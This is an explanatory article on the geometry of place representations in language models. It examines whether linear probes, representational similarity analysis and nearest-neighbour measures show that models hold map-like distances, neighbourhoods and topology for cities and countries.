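# Geometric Structure of Place Representations in Language Models: Distances, Neighbourhoods and Topology

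## What does a linear probe show about places, and what does it leave open?

When a language model reads the name of a place, it converts the name into a long list of numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, reported that a linear probe, which is a simple linear formula applied to these numbers, can estimate the place's latitude and longitude fairly well. Such a formula can exist whether or not the numbers are arranged like a map. We need other methods to test whether the model's numbers for Lisbon are closer to those for Madrid than to those for Tokyo, and whether each town's numbers are surrounded by those of its neighbouring towns.

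Earlier work had already observed that language carries geographic information. Ruder, in the newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, found the result largely unsurprising because much older models such as Word2Vec, which assigns one fixed vector to each word, already related countries to their capitals. Gurnee and Tegmark mainly added scale. Earlier studies had looked at a few hundred well-known cities, while theirs covered tens of thousands of places and models of up to 70 billion parameters.

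### Activations, probes and scores

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The vector's entries at a given layer are the token's activations. In Meta's Llama-2 models, released in 2023, the vector has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A *place representation* is the vector of activations at a given layer after the model processes a place name.

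To find out whether such vectors carry location, researchers use a *linear probe*, a linear regression from activations to some known quantity. They collect the vectors for many places, fit the regression on some of them and test it on the rest. If the predictions for the unseen places are good, the quantity is *linearly decodable*. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which chooses the weights

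$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y .$$

Here $A$ has one row of activations per place, $Y$ holds the true latitudes and longitudes, and the predictions are $A\hat{W}$. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training data. Cross-validation within the training set determines the penalty strength, $\lambda$.

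The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2} .$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. Modell (2026) points out in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* that predictions worse than the mean give a negative value. R² depends on the size of the region because its formula divides the probe's error by the spread of the places in the dataset. A typical error of 20 km would hardly lower R² on a world map, but within New York City it would push R² below zero.

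An error of 500 km matters much more on the East Coast of the United States, where many cities lie that close together, than in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore report a *proximity error* as well as the error in kilometres. For a given place, this is the fraction of all predictions that lie closer to its true position than its own prediction does. Chance performance is 0.5, and lower is better.

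### Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment

The study used three sets of place names. The world set has 39,585 entries from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and includes towns, natural features and structures such as buildings. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views over 2018–2020, reasoning that a language model may never have encountered an obscure place. The United States set (29,997 entries) also includes counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York City set (19,838 entries) comes from the city government's list of points of interest, which includes schools, places of worship, transit stops and public housing.

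Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the base Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at the name's last token, at every layer. They used the last token because these models process text from left to right, so the model has processed the whole name only at that point. They then fitted a separate probe to each layer to find where in the network the coordinates become available. R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, a family of smaller open models. They attribute the gap between the two families to Pythia's smaller training corpus (300 billion tokens against 2 trillion).

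To test whether a linear formula is enough, they also fitted a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. The version of the paper in the proceedings of the 2024 ICLR conference gives these out-of-sample R² values at 60% of each model's depth:

| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| | nonlinear | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
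| Llama-2-13B | linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| | nonlinear | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| | nonlinear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

The nonlinear probe gains at most 0.02 over the linear probe on any of the three sets, and it does worse on New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space linearly, "or at the very least" that space is linearly decodable. The weaker claim is safer, for reasons explained in the next part.

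The world result held up when Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the measurement for Llama-2-7B on the same places and obtained an R² of 0.87, against the published 0.88. But an R² near 0.9 is compatible with quite coarse positions. If a probe explains 91.1% of the variance, its typical error is still about 30% of the spread of the places (the square root of 0.089). For the New York figure of 0.359, the typical error is about 80% of the spread. On the 5,984 test places in one of Barenholtz's comparisons, the Llama-2-7B probe reached 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, yet its median error was 758 km, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. The proximity error also suggests coarse positions. For Llama-2-70B on the world set, it averaged 0.071 across countries, so for a typical place about 7% of all predictions landed closer to the true position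 than that place's own prediction.

Gurnee and Tegmark also list some limits of the data. English Wikipedia favours the English-speaking world, and the kinds of place are unevenly spread (the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the set than any other country). About a quarter of the world names came with a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The study changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing on the name of the state itself. The state's name is still in the input, so for these entries the model is given part of the answer.

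In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed the layers of gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B after fine-tuning them on descriptions of places in Los Angeles and London. Before the fine-tuning, they asked the models to describe locations there from their coordinates. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b scored lower than descriptions picked at random from the training data, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly higher. This task goes from position to text, the reverse of probing, so the results can't be compared with the 0.359 for New York. The scores do suggest that mid-sized models still had little detailed knowledge of single cities well after Llama-2.

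### Why decodability does not settle geometry

R² and proximity error both compare a place's true geographic position with the position the probe predicts. Neither uses the distance between the representations of two places. Two arguments show how much distances on the ground and distances between representations can differ.

The first concerns stretching. Imagine a model whose place representations have only two entries, equal to longitude and latitude in whole degrees. Lisbon is then (−9, 39), Dublin (−6, 53) and Athens (24, 38). A second model holds the same numbers except that its latitude entry is ten times as large, which makes Lisbon (−9, 390), Dublin (−6, 530) and Athens (24, 380). The straight-line distances come out as follows:

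| Pair | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon–Dublin | 14.3 | 140.0 |
| Lisbon–Athens | 33.0 | 34.5 |
| Dublin–Athens | 33.5 | 153.0 |

Lisbon's nearest neighbour is Dublin in the first model, as it is in reality, but Athens in the second. A linear probe still recovers location perfectly from both models, with a weight of 1 on the latitude entry in the first and 0.1 in the second.

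The same holds for any number of dimensions. If an invertible matrix $S$ turns the activations $A$ into $AS$, then a probe with weights $S^{-1}W$ gives $AS\,S^{-1}W = AW$, which is what the old probe gave on the old activations. Without a penalty on the weights, the score cannot change, however much $S$ changes distances and neighbours. A ridge penalty weakens this point somewhat, because it gives the probe some preference for quantities that vary strongly. If the activations vary 100 times less along the direction that stores latitude, the probe needs weights 100 times larger there, and the penalty on them grows 10,000-fold. But cross-validation can offset this by selecting a smaller $\lambda$, and in any case a high R² does not show how large the relevant directions are compared with the others.

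Kornblith et al. (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give reasons to treat distances between activations as a real property of neural networks in general. They note that the next layer can undo an invertible linear transformation, so that the network's output stays the same. But training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and in their experiments with image networks, separate training runs arrived at similar large directions of variation and hence at similar distances between examples. If so, the distances are worth measuring, but they have to be measured directly because a linear probe's score does not reflect them.

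Gurnee and Tegmark's data suggest that distances between places in the model reflect both location and type of place. They reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and found that location must account for enough variance to appear among the top dozen. This is evidence against the extreme case, in which location occupies only directions with little variance. But the first several components separated the places by type. Since large components contribute most to straight-line distance, a lake may well be closer in the model to a lake on another continent than to the town on its own shore.

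It is easy to confuse the probe's output with the model's geometry. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports probes on the smaller models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, some of them fitted with a loss based on geographic distance. It suggests from their low error that the activations encode "the geometry of the world as well" as the values of latitude and longitude. But a distance-based loss measures distance after the probe has mapped the activations to coordinates, so the stretching argument still applies.

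Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the second argument as a possible problem with their results. Suppose the only spatial information a model has is which country a place is in, and it marks each country with its own feature, a vector of length one at right angles to all the others. With three countries, a place in France would be (1, 0, 0), a place in Spain (0, 1, 0) and a place in Japan (0, 0, 1). The distance between any two countries is then √(1² + 1²) = √2, so Spain is as far from France as Japan is, and all places within one country share the same point.

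A probe can still produce a good world map from features that only identify a place's country. It gives the French feature a latitude weight of 46 and a longitude weight of 2, the Spanish one 40 and −4, and so on, so that each place lands at the centre of its country. The residual stream has ample room for these features because it has thousands of dimensions and the world has around 200 countries. A probe could use the same features to produce a false map with Spain and Japan swapped, and it would fit equally well. All of the geometry in the output comes from the coordinates the researcher used to fit the probe.

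A probe could plausibly recover coordinates from features that only encode which country or state a place is in. Barenholtz found that a predictor given only each place's true country reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe. Modell found that, within the United States, many of the spatial features a probe can read from Llama-2-7B pick out single states. Membership features would produce this pattern, but a finely detailed continuous map would also let a probe separate the states. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to distinguish the two by keeping whole countries out of the probe's training data, and described the result as weak evidence for real spatial features.

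### What a map could preserve

"The model has a map" can mean several things, and a model may satisfy some of them without the others.

The most demanding claim about the geometry of place representations is that they preserve *exact distances up to scale*, meaning that the distance between any two representations equals the distance on the ground times the same constant. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) arranges transformations of representations in a hierarchy. Shifting all the vectors together or rotating them changes no distance, and uniform rescaling changes only the constant. General invertible linear transformations form a broader group, and most of them change the ratios between distances.

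A model might instead preserve the *rank order of distances*. If Lisbon is closer to Dublin than to Athens on the ground, it is also closer in the model, but the distances need not be proportional. Distances in the model could grow with the square root of distance on the ground, which would make remote places seem bunched together. Representational similarity analysis tests for this kind of agreement by correlating two tables of pairwise distances.

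Preserving *neighbourhoods* requires only that each place's nearest places on the ground are also its nearest in the model. Long distances can still be wrong. A model could give every European city the right neighbours and still put Europe closer to Australia than to Africa.

*Topology* concerns only how the parts of a space are connected. Modell makes this precise by treating a concept such as location as a space of possible values (a rectangle of land, say) and a representation as a map that assigns a different vector to each value. If the vectors also change continuously with location, they form a surface, the *representation manifold*, which under mild conditions is topologically equivalent to the original space. For the rectangle, the manifold is a sheet that can bend, twist and stretch, but it cannot tear, and separate parts of it cannot merge.

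*Decodable coordinates* have no clear place in this order. If a linear formula recovered location perfectly from vectors that change continuously with location, the topology would have to be right, since two places with the same vector could not have different coordinates. Distances could still be badly wrong. For example, a model might lay out a line of places as a coil with a radius of 10 and a rise of 1 per turn. Height along the coil gives the position on the line exactly, so a linear probe scores 1. But two places a full turn apart are only 1 unit from each other, while two places half a turn apart are about 20 units from each other. Correct topology doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work either, because a sheet that curls round on itself keeps its topology, but a linear probe can no longer read the position along the curl.

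Curved layouts of this general kind occur. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that in word embeddings for historical years each main direction varies like a wave, but a linear probe can still recover the year by combining the waves. Latitude and longitude may also not be the quantities that a model encodes most cleanly. For places in the United States, Modell found another function of location that a linear probe predicts from Llama-2-7B better than it predicts either coordinate.

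The following table applies the two arguments to each property.

| Property | Survives any invertible linear stretching? | Present if the model holds only country features? |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable coordinates | Yes | Yes, to the nearest country centre |
| Topology | Yes | No, the surface breaks up into separate points |
| Neighbourhoods | No | Only in that compatriots are closer than foreigners |
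| Rank order of distances | No | Only in that compatriots are closer than foreigners |
| Exact distances up to scale | No | No |

In practice each of these is a matter of degree, and a real model will show some of each.

### The question of a world model

Much of the interest in these results comes from a broader dispute over whether language models hold "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the world behind the text. Gurnee and Tegmark set out to decide between these views. They favoured the second and concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but acknowledged that a set of coordinates is not yet a causal model.

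The geometry of a model's place representations affects what the model could work out for itself. A model with only country labels would have to learn from text every fact such as Spain being nearer to France than to Japan. If the distances between its representations follow those on the ground, the representations already contain such comparisons, even for two towns that no document mentions together. Barenholtz argues that decodability alone cannot distinguish these cases, because static word vectors, which involve no processing of context, reach an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the same world places. On this account, a map should support ordering places within a country, or locating one country relative to a distant one. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. Accurate geometry alone would not prove that they have them, because a network can carry information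 that it never uses, a caution that Gurnee and Tegmark attach to their own probes.

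## Do distances inside the model match distances on the ground?

The most direct test is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates distances between places inside the model with distances on the ground. Neuroscientists introduced it in 2008 to compare patterns of brain activity with other descriptions of the same stimuli. Its advantage over a probe is that it involves no fitting to coordinates, so the coordinates cannot influence the distances found in the model.

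### How the comparison works

The researcher starts with a list of places and computes the great-circle distance between every two of them. For two places with latitudes $\varphi_1, \varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$, on an Earth of radius $r$ (about 6,371 km), this distance is

$$d = 2r \arcsin \sqrt{\sin^2\!\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \, \sin^2\!\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}} .$$

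A list of $n$ places has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 countries give 4,950 distances.

The researcher then runs each name through the model, saves the place representations at one layer, and computes the distance between each pair using one of several measures. *Euclidean distance* is the length of the straight line between two vectors. *Cosine distance* is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. *Correlation distance* is 1 minus the correlation between the entries of the two vectors.

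The last step is to correlate the two tables of distances, counting each pair of places once. Pearson's correlation is highest when one set of distances is a straight-line function of the other. Spearman's correlation does the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the distances matters. Kendall's τ also depends only on order, but it works by counting. It takes two pairs of places at a time, such as London–Paris and London–Tokyo. The comparison is concordant if the pair that is farther apart on the ground is also farther apart in the model, and discordant if the model has them the other way round. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant comparisons and no ties,

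$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D} .$$

A τ of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and unrelated orders give a τ of about 0.

Four cities are enough for an example. The distances on the ground are real, and those in the model are invented:

| Pair | On the ground | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| London–Paris | 340 km | 0.20 |
| London–New York | 5,570 km | 0.35 |
| Paris–New York | 5,840 km | 0.45 |
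| London–Tokyo | 9,560 km | 0.60 |
| Paris–Tokyo | 9,710 km | 0.55 |
| New York–Tokyo | 10,850 km | 0.50 |

Six pairs of cities give 15 comparisons, and the model has the right order in 12 of them. The other 3 are comparisons between distances from Tokyo. On the ground, London is the nearest of the other three cities to Tokyo and New York is the farthest, but the model reverses this order. So τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

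The same six distances give a Spearman correlation of 0.77 and a Pearson correlation of 0.93. The Pearson correlation is so high mainly because London and Paris are far closer than any other pair in both columns. A τ from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a Pearson correlation from another.

### The result for DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo

*More than Correlation*, a 2023 paper from Harvard, contains the clearest published RSA of places, though it covers two small models that were already old at the time, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). *More than Correlation* takes a public list of world cities, keeps the 100 countries with the most entries, and uses the average coordinates of each country's cities as that country's position on the ground. The model representations come from layer 16 of DeBERTa-v2 and layer 24 of GPT-Neo.

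For each country, they checked whether its distances to the other countries came in the same order in the model as on the ground. This gave one τ per country, and they averaged these instead of computing a single τ over all pairs. The mean was 0.202 when they compared representations by Spearman correlation, 0.207 with cosine distance and 0.213 with Euclidean distance. Without ties, a τ of 0.2 means that the model puts about 60% of the comparisons in the right order, against 50% by chance.

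The paper also reports that τ was statistically significant for 5 of 20 countries. That seems low given an average τ of 0.2, because with 99 distances per country, a τ of about 0.13 would normally be significant at the 5% level. If the team compared the 20 countries only with one another, the threshold would be roughly 0.3, which would fit the count better, but the paper does not describe the calculation.

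The team describe the findings as "not highly robust or conclusive" and turn to probes for stronger evidence. Yet in their introduction they claim a "high correlation" between real distances and the distances between city names in DeBERTa-v2. The RSA they report does not support this, because it compares countries rather than cities, its heatmaps come from GPT-Neo, and they give only one set of averages without saying which model it belongs to.

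Even the modest score may partly reflect spelling rather than geography. Many cities share a name, so the team added the administrative district to each one, as in "London, Ontario". They also spelled the names in the original language. Countries that share a language often lie close together, as in Spanish-speaking Latin America, and their cities and districts have similar-looking names. A model could place such countries near each other because of the spelling. In the heatmaps, Canada is the closest country to the United States and Iran the most distant, which is consistent with both geography and language.

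Other choices in the set-up could have raised or lowered the score. The prompt was "The latitude and longitude of [place name] is", which should draw out whatever location information the models encode. But the team averaged the activations over all the tokens, including the words shared by every prompt, and this may have blurred the differences between places.

### Pairs that share a place

Each city in the four-city example enters three of the six distances, so if the model's representation of Tokyo is unusual, three distances change together. An ordinary significance test ignores this and treats the six distances as independent observations. It would give a p-value of about 7%, because 49 of the 720 possible orderings of six numbers reach a τ of 0.6 or more.

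The *Mantel test* accounts for this dependence. The researcher shuffles the place names in one of the tables, so that whole rows and columns move together, and computes the correlation again. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the true labels do. Four cities allow only 24 arrangements (including the true one), and 6 of them reach a τ of 0.6, so the p-value is 25%. Those 6 are the arrangements that leave Tokyo in its place. Swapping the labels of London, Paris and New York in any way doesn't change the score, so the τ of 0.6 shows only that the model puts Tokyo far from the other three.

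As places are added, the number of pairs soon becomes a misleading measure of how much independent data there is. *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation* (2026), which studies representations learned from satellite data rather than text, correlates two tables of distances over 499,500 pairs of cities. These pairs come from just 1,000 cities, each of which appears in 999 pairs, so the paper tests the correlation by shuffling the labels 999 times.

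Legendre, Fortin and Borcard objected in 2015 that the Mantel test checks only whether two sets of distances correlate, which is narrower than whether two things are related at all. Nguyen and Eisenstein (2016) discuss this objection in *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation*, which examines the test as a way to detect dialect words, whose use varies by region. Suppose that four towns lie at the corners of a square whose sides run north-south and east-west, and that a model stores only how far east each town is. The model has one coordinate exactly right, but it gives the same representation to two towns that differ only in latitude, and the Pearson correlation between its distances and those on the ground is just 0.5.

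With noisy data, this weakness can hide a real pattern. Nguyen and Eisenstein simulated a word that becomes steadily more common in one direction across the Netherlands, and repeated the simulation for 120 directions. For some directions, the Mantel test almost never found the pattern. They propose a different test, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect any form of dependence if there is enough data. It found the pattern about equally often in every direction.

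They still accept the Mantel test where distances are themselves the object of study, as is the case here, so the objection does not undermine a positive result. It does mean that a model could fail the test and still hold a lot of information about location. A small p-value also does not show that the match is strong, because with enough places even a very weak correlation is significant.

### What else the distances contain

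Two place representations differ in more than location. Modell describes the situation with a simple model, in which a representation $x$ is the sum of a part that depends on the location $z$ and a part that depends on everything else, $\xi$:

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi) .$$

For a place name, $\xi$ would include the language of the name, how famous the place is and whether it is a town or a lake. If the two parts lie at right angles to each other, the squared distance between two places is also a sum:

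$$\|x - x'\|^2 = \|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 + \|\eta(\xi) - \eta(\xi')\|^2 .$$

RSA on the full activations measures the total, so the second term acts as noise, and its effect can be large. Suppose place representations vary equally and independently in 20 directions, two of which form a perfect flat map. If the variation is normally distributed, the correlation between squared distances on the map and in the full space is only $\sqrt{2/20}$, or 0.32. The corresponding τ is a little under 0.2, close to the average in *More than Correlation*. Real activations don't fit these assumptions, but the calculation shows that a τ of 0.2 could come from either an excellent map that accounts for a tenth of the variance or a faint geographic tendency across the whole space.

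Some of the noise comes from how names are split into tokens. Karkada and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation among the names of US states in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. The first direction mostly reflected tokenisation and was strongly active for states with two-token names, such as New York and North Dakota. They excluded it before comparing the others with a theory in which words for nearby places occur together more often. An RSA on the full activations would have included this direction, and New York would have appeared closer to North Dakota for no geographic reason.

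Information other than location can also raise a score. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) applies RSA to people's judgements of which words are similar, and traces the agreement between those judgements and language models to a *concreteness effect*, the difference between concrete and abstract words. Language, climate and wealth could similarly raise the score for places, since neighbouring countries tend to be alike in all three.

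Cosine distances also depend on whether a researcher first subtracts the average representation from each one, a step called *centring*. Transformer activations tend to lie in a narrow cone because they share a large common component, whatever the input, and removing it can change which of two places is closer to a third. Suppose four places have the representations A = (10, 1, 0), B = (10, 4, 0), C = (10, 0, 1) and D = (10, −5, −1). The cosine distance from A is 0.039 to B and 0.010 to C, so C is closer. The average of the four vectors is (10, 0, 0). After centring, A and B point in the same direction, so the cosine distance from A is 0 to B and 1 to C, and B is closer. Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, so the choice matters only for measures based on angles.

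The match also depends on how researchers extract the activations. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares the similarities between 5,000 nouns inside eight instruction-tuned models with the word associations that the same models produce. The match was best in the early to middle layers when prompts focused on a word's meaning, and in later layers when activations were averaged over many natural sentences. An RSA of places that uses a single layer and a single prompt could therefore miss the best match.

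### Measuring inside a subspace

If location occupies only part of the space, researchers can measure distances within that part. But finding it requires the true coordinates, which creates a risk of overfitting that RSA avoids. When each vector has 4,096 entries and there are only 100 countries, an unpenalised regression can map even random vectors exactly to the true coordinates. The distances between the predicted positions would then match those on the ground perfectly, even though the vectors contained no geographic information.

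The remedy is to fit the subspace on some places and measure distances only between others. Modell did this with Llama-2-7B, fitting on half of 17,381 US places and scoring on the other half. A random split is still a fairly easy test because most test places have near neighbours in the training half.

The comparison also depends on how the researcher measures distances in the subspace. A probe's predictions are in degrees of latitude and longitude, so they no longer show any of the stretching described earlier. Measuring the model's own geometry requires keeping the activations at their original scale. Modell's method does this with two regressions. The first predicts functions of location from the activations, which shows what a linear formula can read out. Only the second, which predicts the activations from those functions, preserves the stretching. It shows how far and in what direction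 the activations move as location changes.

### Straight lines and curved surfaces

Even within the right subspace, straight-line distance may be the wrong measure. For example, London and Tokyo are 9,560 km apart along the Earth's surface, but a straight tunnel between them would be about 8,690 km long. For London and Paris, the two lengths are practically equal. On a surface that bends more sharply, such as the coil described earlier, the difference can be much larger.

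Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that the length of the shortest path along the surface may be the more meaningful distance. They assume that the vectors for a concept all have length one and form a representation manifold, as defined earlier. They also assume, for nearby values of the concept only, that the cosine similarity of their representations is a function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values, and that it falls as that distance grows. For places, $d$ would be the great-circle distance.

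From these assumptions they prove that paths keep their lengths, apart from a change of unit. The idea is simple. For two vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where θ is the angle between them. Over a small step, the cosine falls from 1 by about $-g'(0)\,d^2$, so the step has a length of about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$. A long path consists of many small steps, so

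$$\text{length on the surface} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{length in the concept} .$$

If both assumptions hold for places, distances along the surface are proportional to distances on the ground, however much the surface bends, but RSA with straight-line distances could still give a poor score.

Modell and colleagues estimate such paths by connecting each representation to its K nearest neighbours, using the smallest K that links all the points into one network, and then finding the shortest route through it. They tried this on years, dates and colours but not on places. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, route lengths had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Cosine similarity reflected the number of days only for dates close together.

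Their result for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, is more relevant to maps. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. But the distances were not proportional to elapsed time, because recent years were more spread out. When the team replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, the Pearson correlation between distances in the model and distances on this new scale reached 0.99. On the logarithmic scale, the 49 years from 1950 to 1999 take up more than twice the length of the 50 years from 1900 to 1950. The team chose the logarithm only after the plain scale had failed, so the high correlation is partly a result of searching for a good fit.

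A model might stretch geography in the same way, representing places farther apart in regions that its training text covers in detail. Great-circle distance would then be the wrong standard for judging an otherwise orderly map.

With this method, one false link between distant parts of the surface creates a short cut that can distort many route lengths at once, so researchers often have to remove such links by hand. For the embeddings, the team also had to reduce the vectors to their first few principal components before the distances matched. They doubt that the discarded components were noise, since these often had clear structure too. Their explanation is that similarity in a model involves much more than closeness in date or hue, and the same is presumably true of places.

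### What is known about newer models

No published study appears to report a correlation between great-circle distances and the distances among place representations in a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), whose paper *The Culture Within* examines how Llama-3.1-8B and the more recent Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B handle social norms. Each prompt described an everyday situation, such as a guest handing over a present, and named the country where it took place. For each of 75 countries, they averaged the activations at the point where the answer begins, then computed the cosine distances between these averages.

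The models' features for countries in the same world region were closer together than those for countries in different regions. The average distance within a region was 0.78 of the distance between regions for Llama, 0.81 for Gemma and 0.72 for Qwen. The ratio would be 1 if all country features were at right angles, so these results count against that extreme case. But they are weak evidence for a map, because a model that only grouped countries by region would also give a ratio below 1.

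*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) has the same limitation at the country level. It tests whether BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 represent two cities in the same country more similarly than two cities in different countries, using 3,527 cities. A model that encoded only which country each city is in would produce that result.

Arif and colleagues also checked whether the models' distances between countries reflect culture. They built a profile of each country from the World Values Survey, with 35 numbers on matters such as religion, family and trust, and computed the distances between these profiles. For the 43 countries in the survey, the Spearman correlation with the model's distances was 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. After they removed the influence of great-circle distance, world region and subregion from both sets of distances, the correlations fell to 0.25,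 0.23 and 0.44. All three remained significant in a Mantel-style test with 2,000 shuffles.

So the distances contain cultural similarity that location does not explain. They must also contain some geographic signal, because removing geography lowered the correlations, which would not have happened if the distances were unrelated to the map. The study does not give the size of this signal. The prompts may have understated it, because a question about manners is more likely to draw on what a model holds about a country's culture than on what it holds about the country's position.

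Measurement noise is probably not the main reason the match with regions is so loose. Over 2,775 pairs of countries, the Spearman correlation between distances in Llama and Qwen was 0.86, and each had a correlation of 0.70 with distances in Gemma. Three models from different developers would be unlikely to agree this well if the distances were mostly random. They seem to share an arrangement of countries that only partly reflects geography.

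The choice of layer mattered considerably. Arif and colleagues fixed one layer per model in advance and found correlations with the survey of 0.34 for Llama and 0.28 for Gemma. At each model's best layer, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.53. Fixing the layer beforehand protects against picking a flattering result, but the correlation at a single layer can understate what a model contains.

Other recent studies look for spatial order without comparing all the distances. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) study commercial embedding models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, which return one vector per text and do not expose their internal activations. They choose a few examples at opposite ends of a scale, take the difference between their vectors as an axis, and rank other items along it. They conclude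 that the embeddings contain meaningful spatial structure. But embeddings could give the correct ranking along one axis, or the correct latitudes, and still get the distances between places badly wrong. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) starts from the distances between cities, but uses them to fit the layout.

Chu and colleagues clustered the internal activations of their fine-tuned models and found patterns consistent with spatial organisation in Los Angeles and London. Their models received coordinates instead of place names, and some versions encoded them in a way designed to preserve spatial relationships. Part of the pattern could therefore have come from the input.

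A direct RSA on a current model would fill the most obvious gap, but on a world map it would mainly test long distances. About 85% of pairs of points spread evenly over the globe are more than 5,000 km apart. *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation* reports that the difference between two cities' satellite representations grows mainly over the first 5,000 km. If language models have a similar pattern, distance would have little effect on how much the representations differ for most pairs in a worldwide RSA, and the score could be low even for a model that arranges nearby towns well.

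## Are neighbouring places also close together inside the model?

A worldwide RSA mainly tests long distances, so researchers need a separate test for neighbourhoods. They can compare a list of the places nearest to Ghent on the ground with a list of those nearest to it in the model, to see whether Ghent is also close to Bruges and Antwerp inside the model.

### Comparing lists of neighbours

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of a place's $k$ nearest places on the ground that are also among its $k$ nearest in the model. If $G_k(i)$ is the first list for place $i$ and $M_k(i)$ the second, then

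$$\text{overlap}_k(i) = \frac{|G_k(i) \cap M_k(i)|}{k} ,$$

and the model's score is the average over all places. With $n$ places in random order, the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 places. *From Associations to Activations* applies the same formula to ordinary words, with values of $k$ from 5 to 200. For places, $k$ sets the scale of the test. A city's 5 nearest cities may all lie in one province, while its 200 nearest may span several countries.

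Overlap counts every miss equally. If the model replaces a town's tenth-nearest neighbour with its eleventh-nearest, the score drops as much as if it had picked a town on another continent. Two measures from the field of data visualisation also take the size of the error into account. *Trustworthiness* falls when the model contains false neighbours, and falls further the more distant they really are:

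$$T_k = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i} \; \sum_{j \in M_k(i) \setminus G_k(i)} \bigl(r(i,j) - k\bigr) .$$

The inner sum runs over the places that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ in the model but not on the ground, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ by distance from $i$ on the ground. *Continuity* swaps the roles of ground and model, so it falls when neighbours on the ground are not neighbours in the model. Both measures are 1 when the neighbourhoods match exactly and about 0.5 when the places are arranged at random.

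Each false neighbour takes the place of a true one, so the two kinds of error are equally common, but one kind can be much larger than the other. Suppose a model mixes up Georgia in the Caucasus with the US state of Georgia and places 100 towns from one on top of 100 towns from the other. For these 200 towns and $k = 10$, the overlap is a little under one half. Continuity is about 0.98, because the lost neighbours only drop to about 11th to 21st place in the model's ranking. Trustworthiness is about 0.6, because the false neighbours are on another continent and so rank far down by true distance.

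The opposite happens if a model pushes countries apart. Strasbourg then loses Kehl, the German town across the Rhine, as a neighbour and gains a French town slightly farther away. Losing Kehl is a large error and gaining the French town is a small one, so continuity falls more.

### Right countries, scrambled cities

A model can get global distances almost perfectly right and still have hardly any correct neighbours. For example, a straight road might cross ten countries, with 100 cities in each and 1 km between consecutive cities. A model could put every country in the right position but shuffle the cities at random inside each one.

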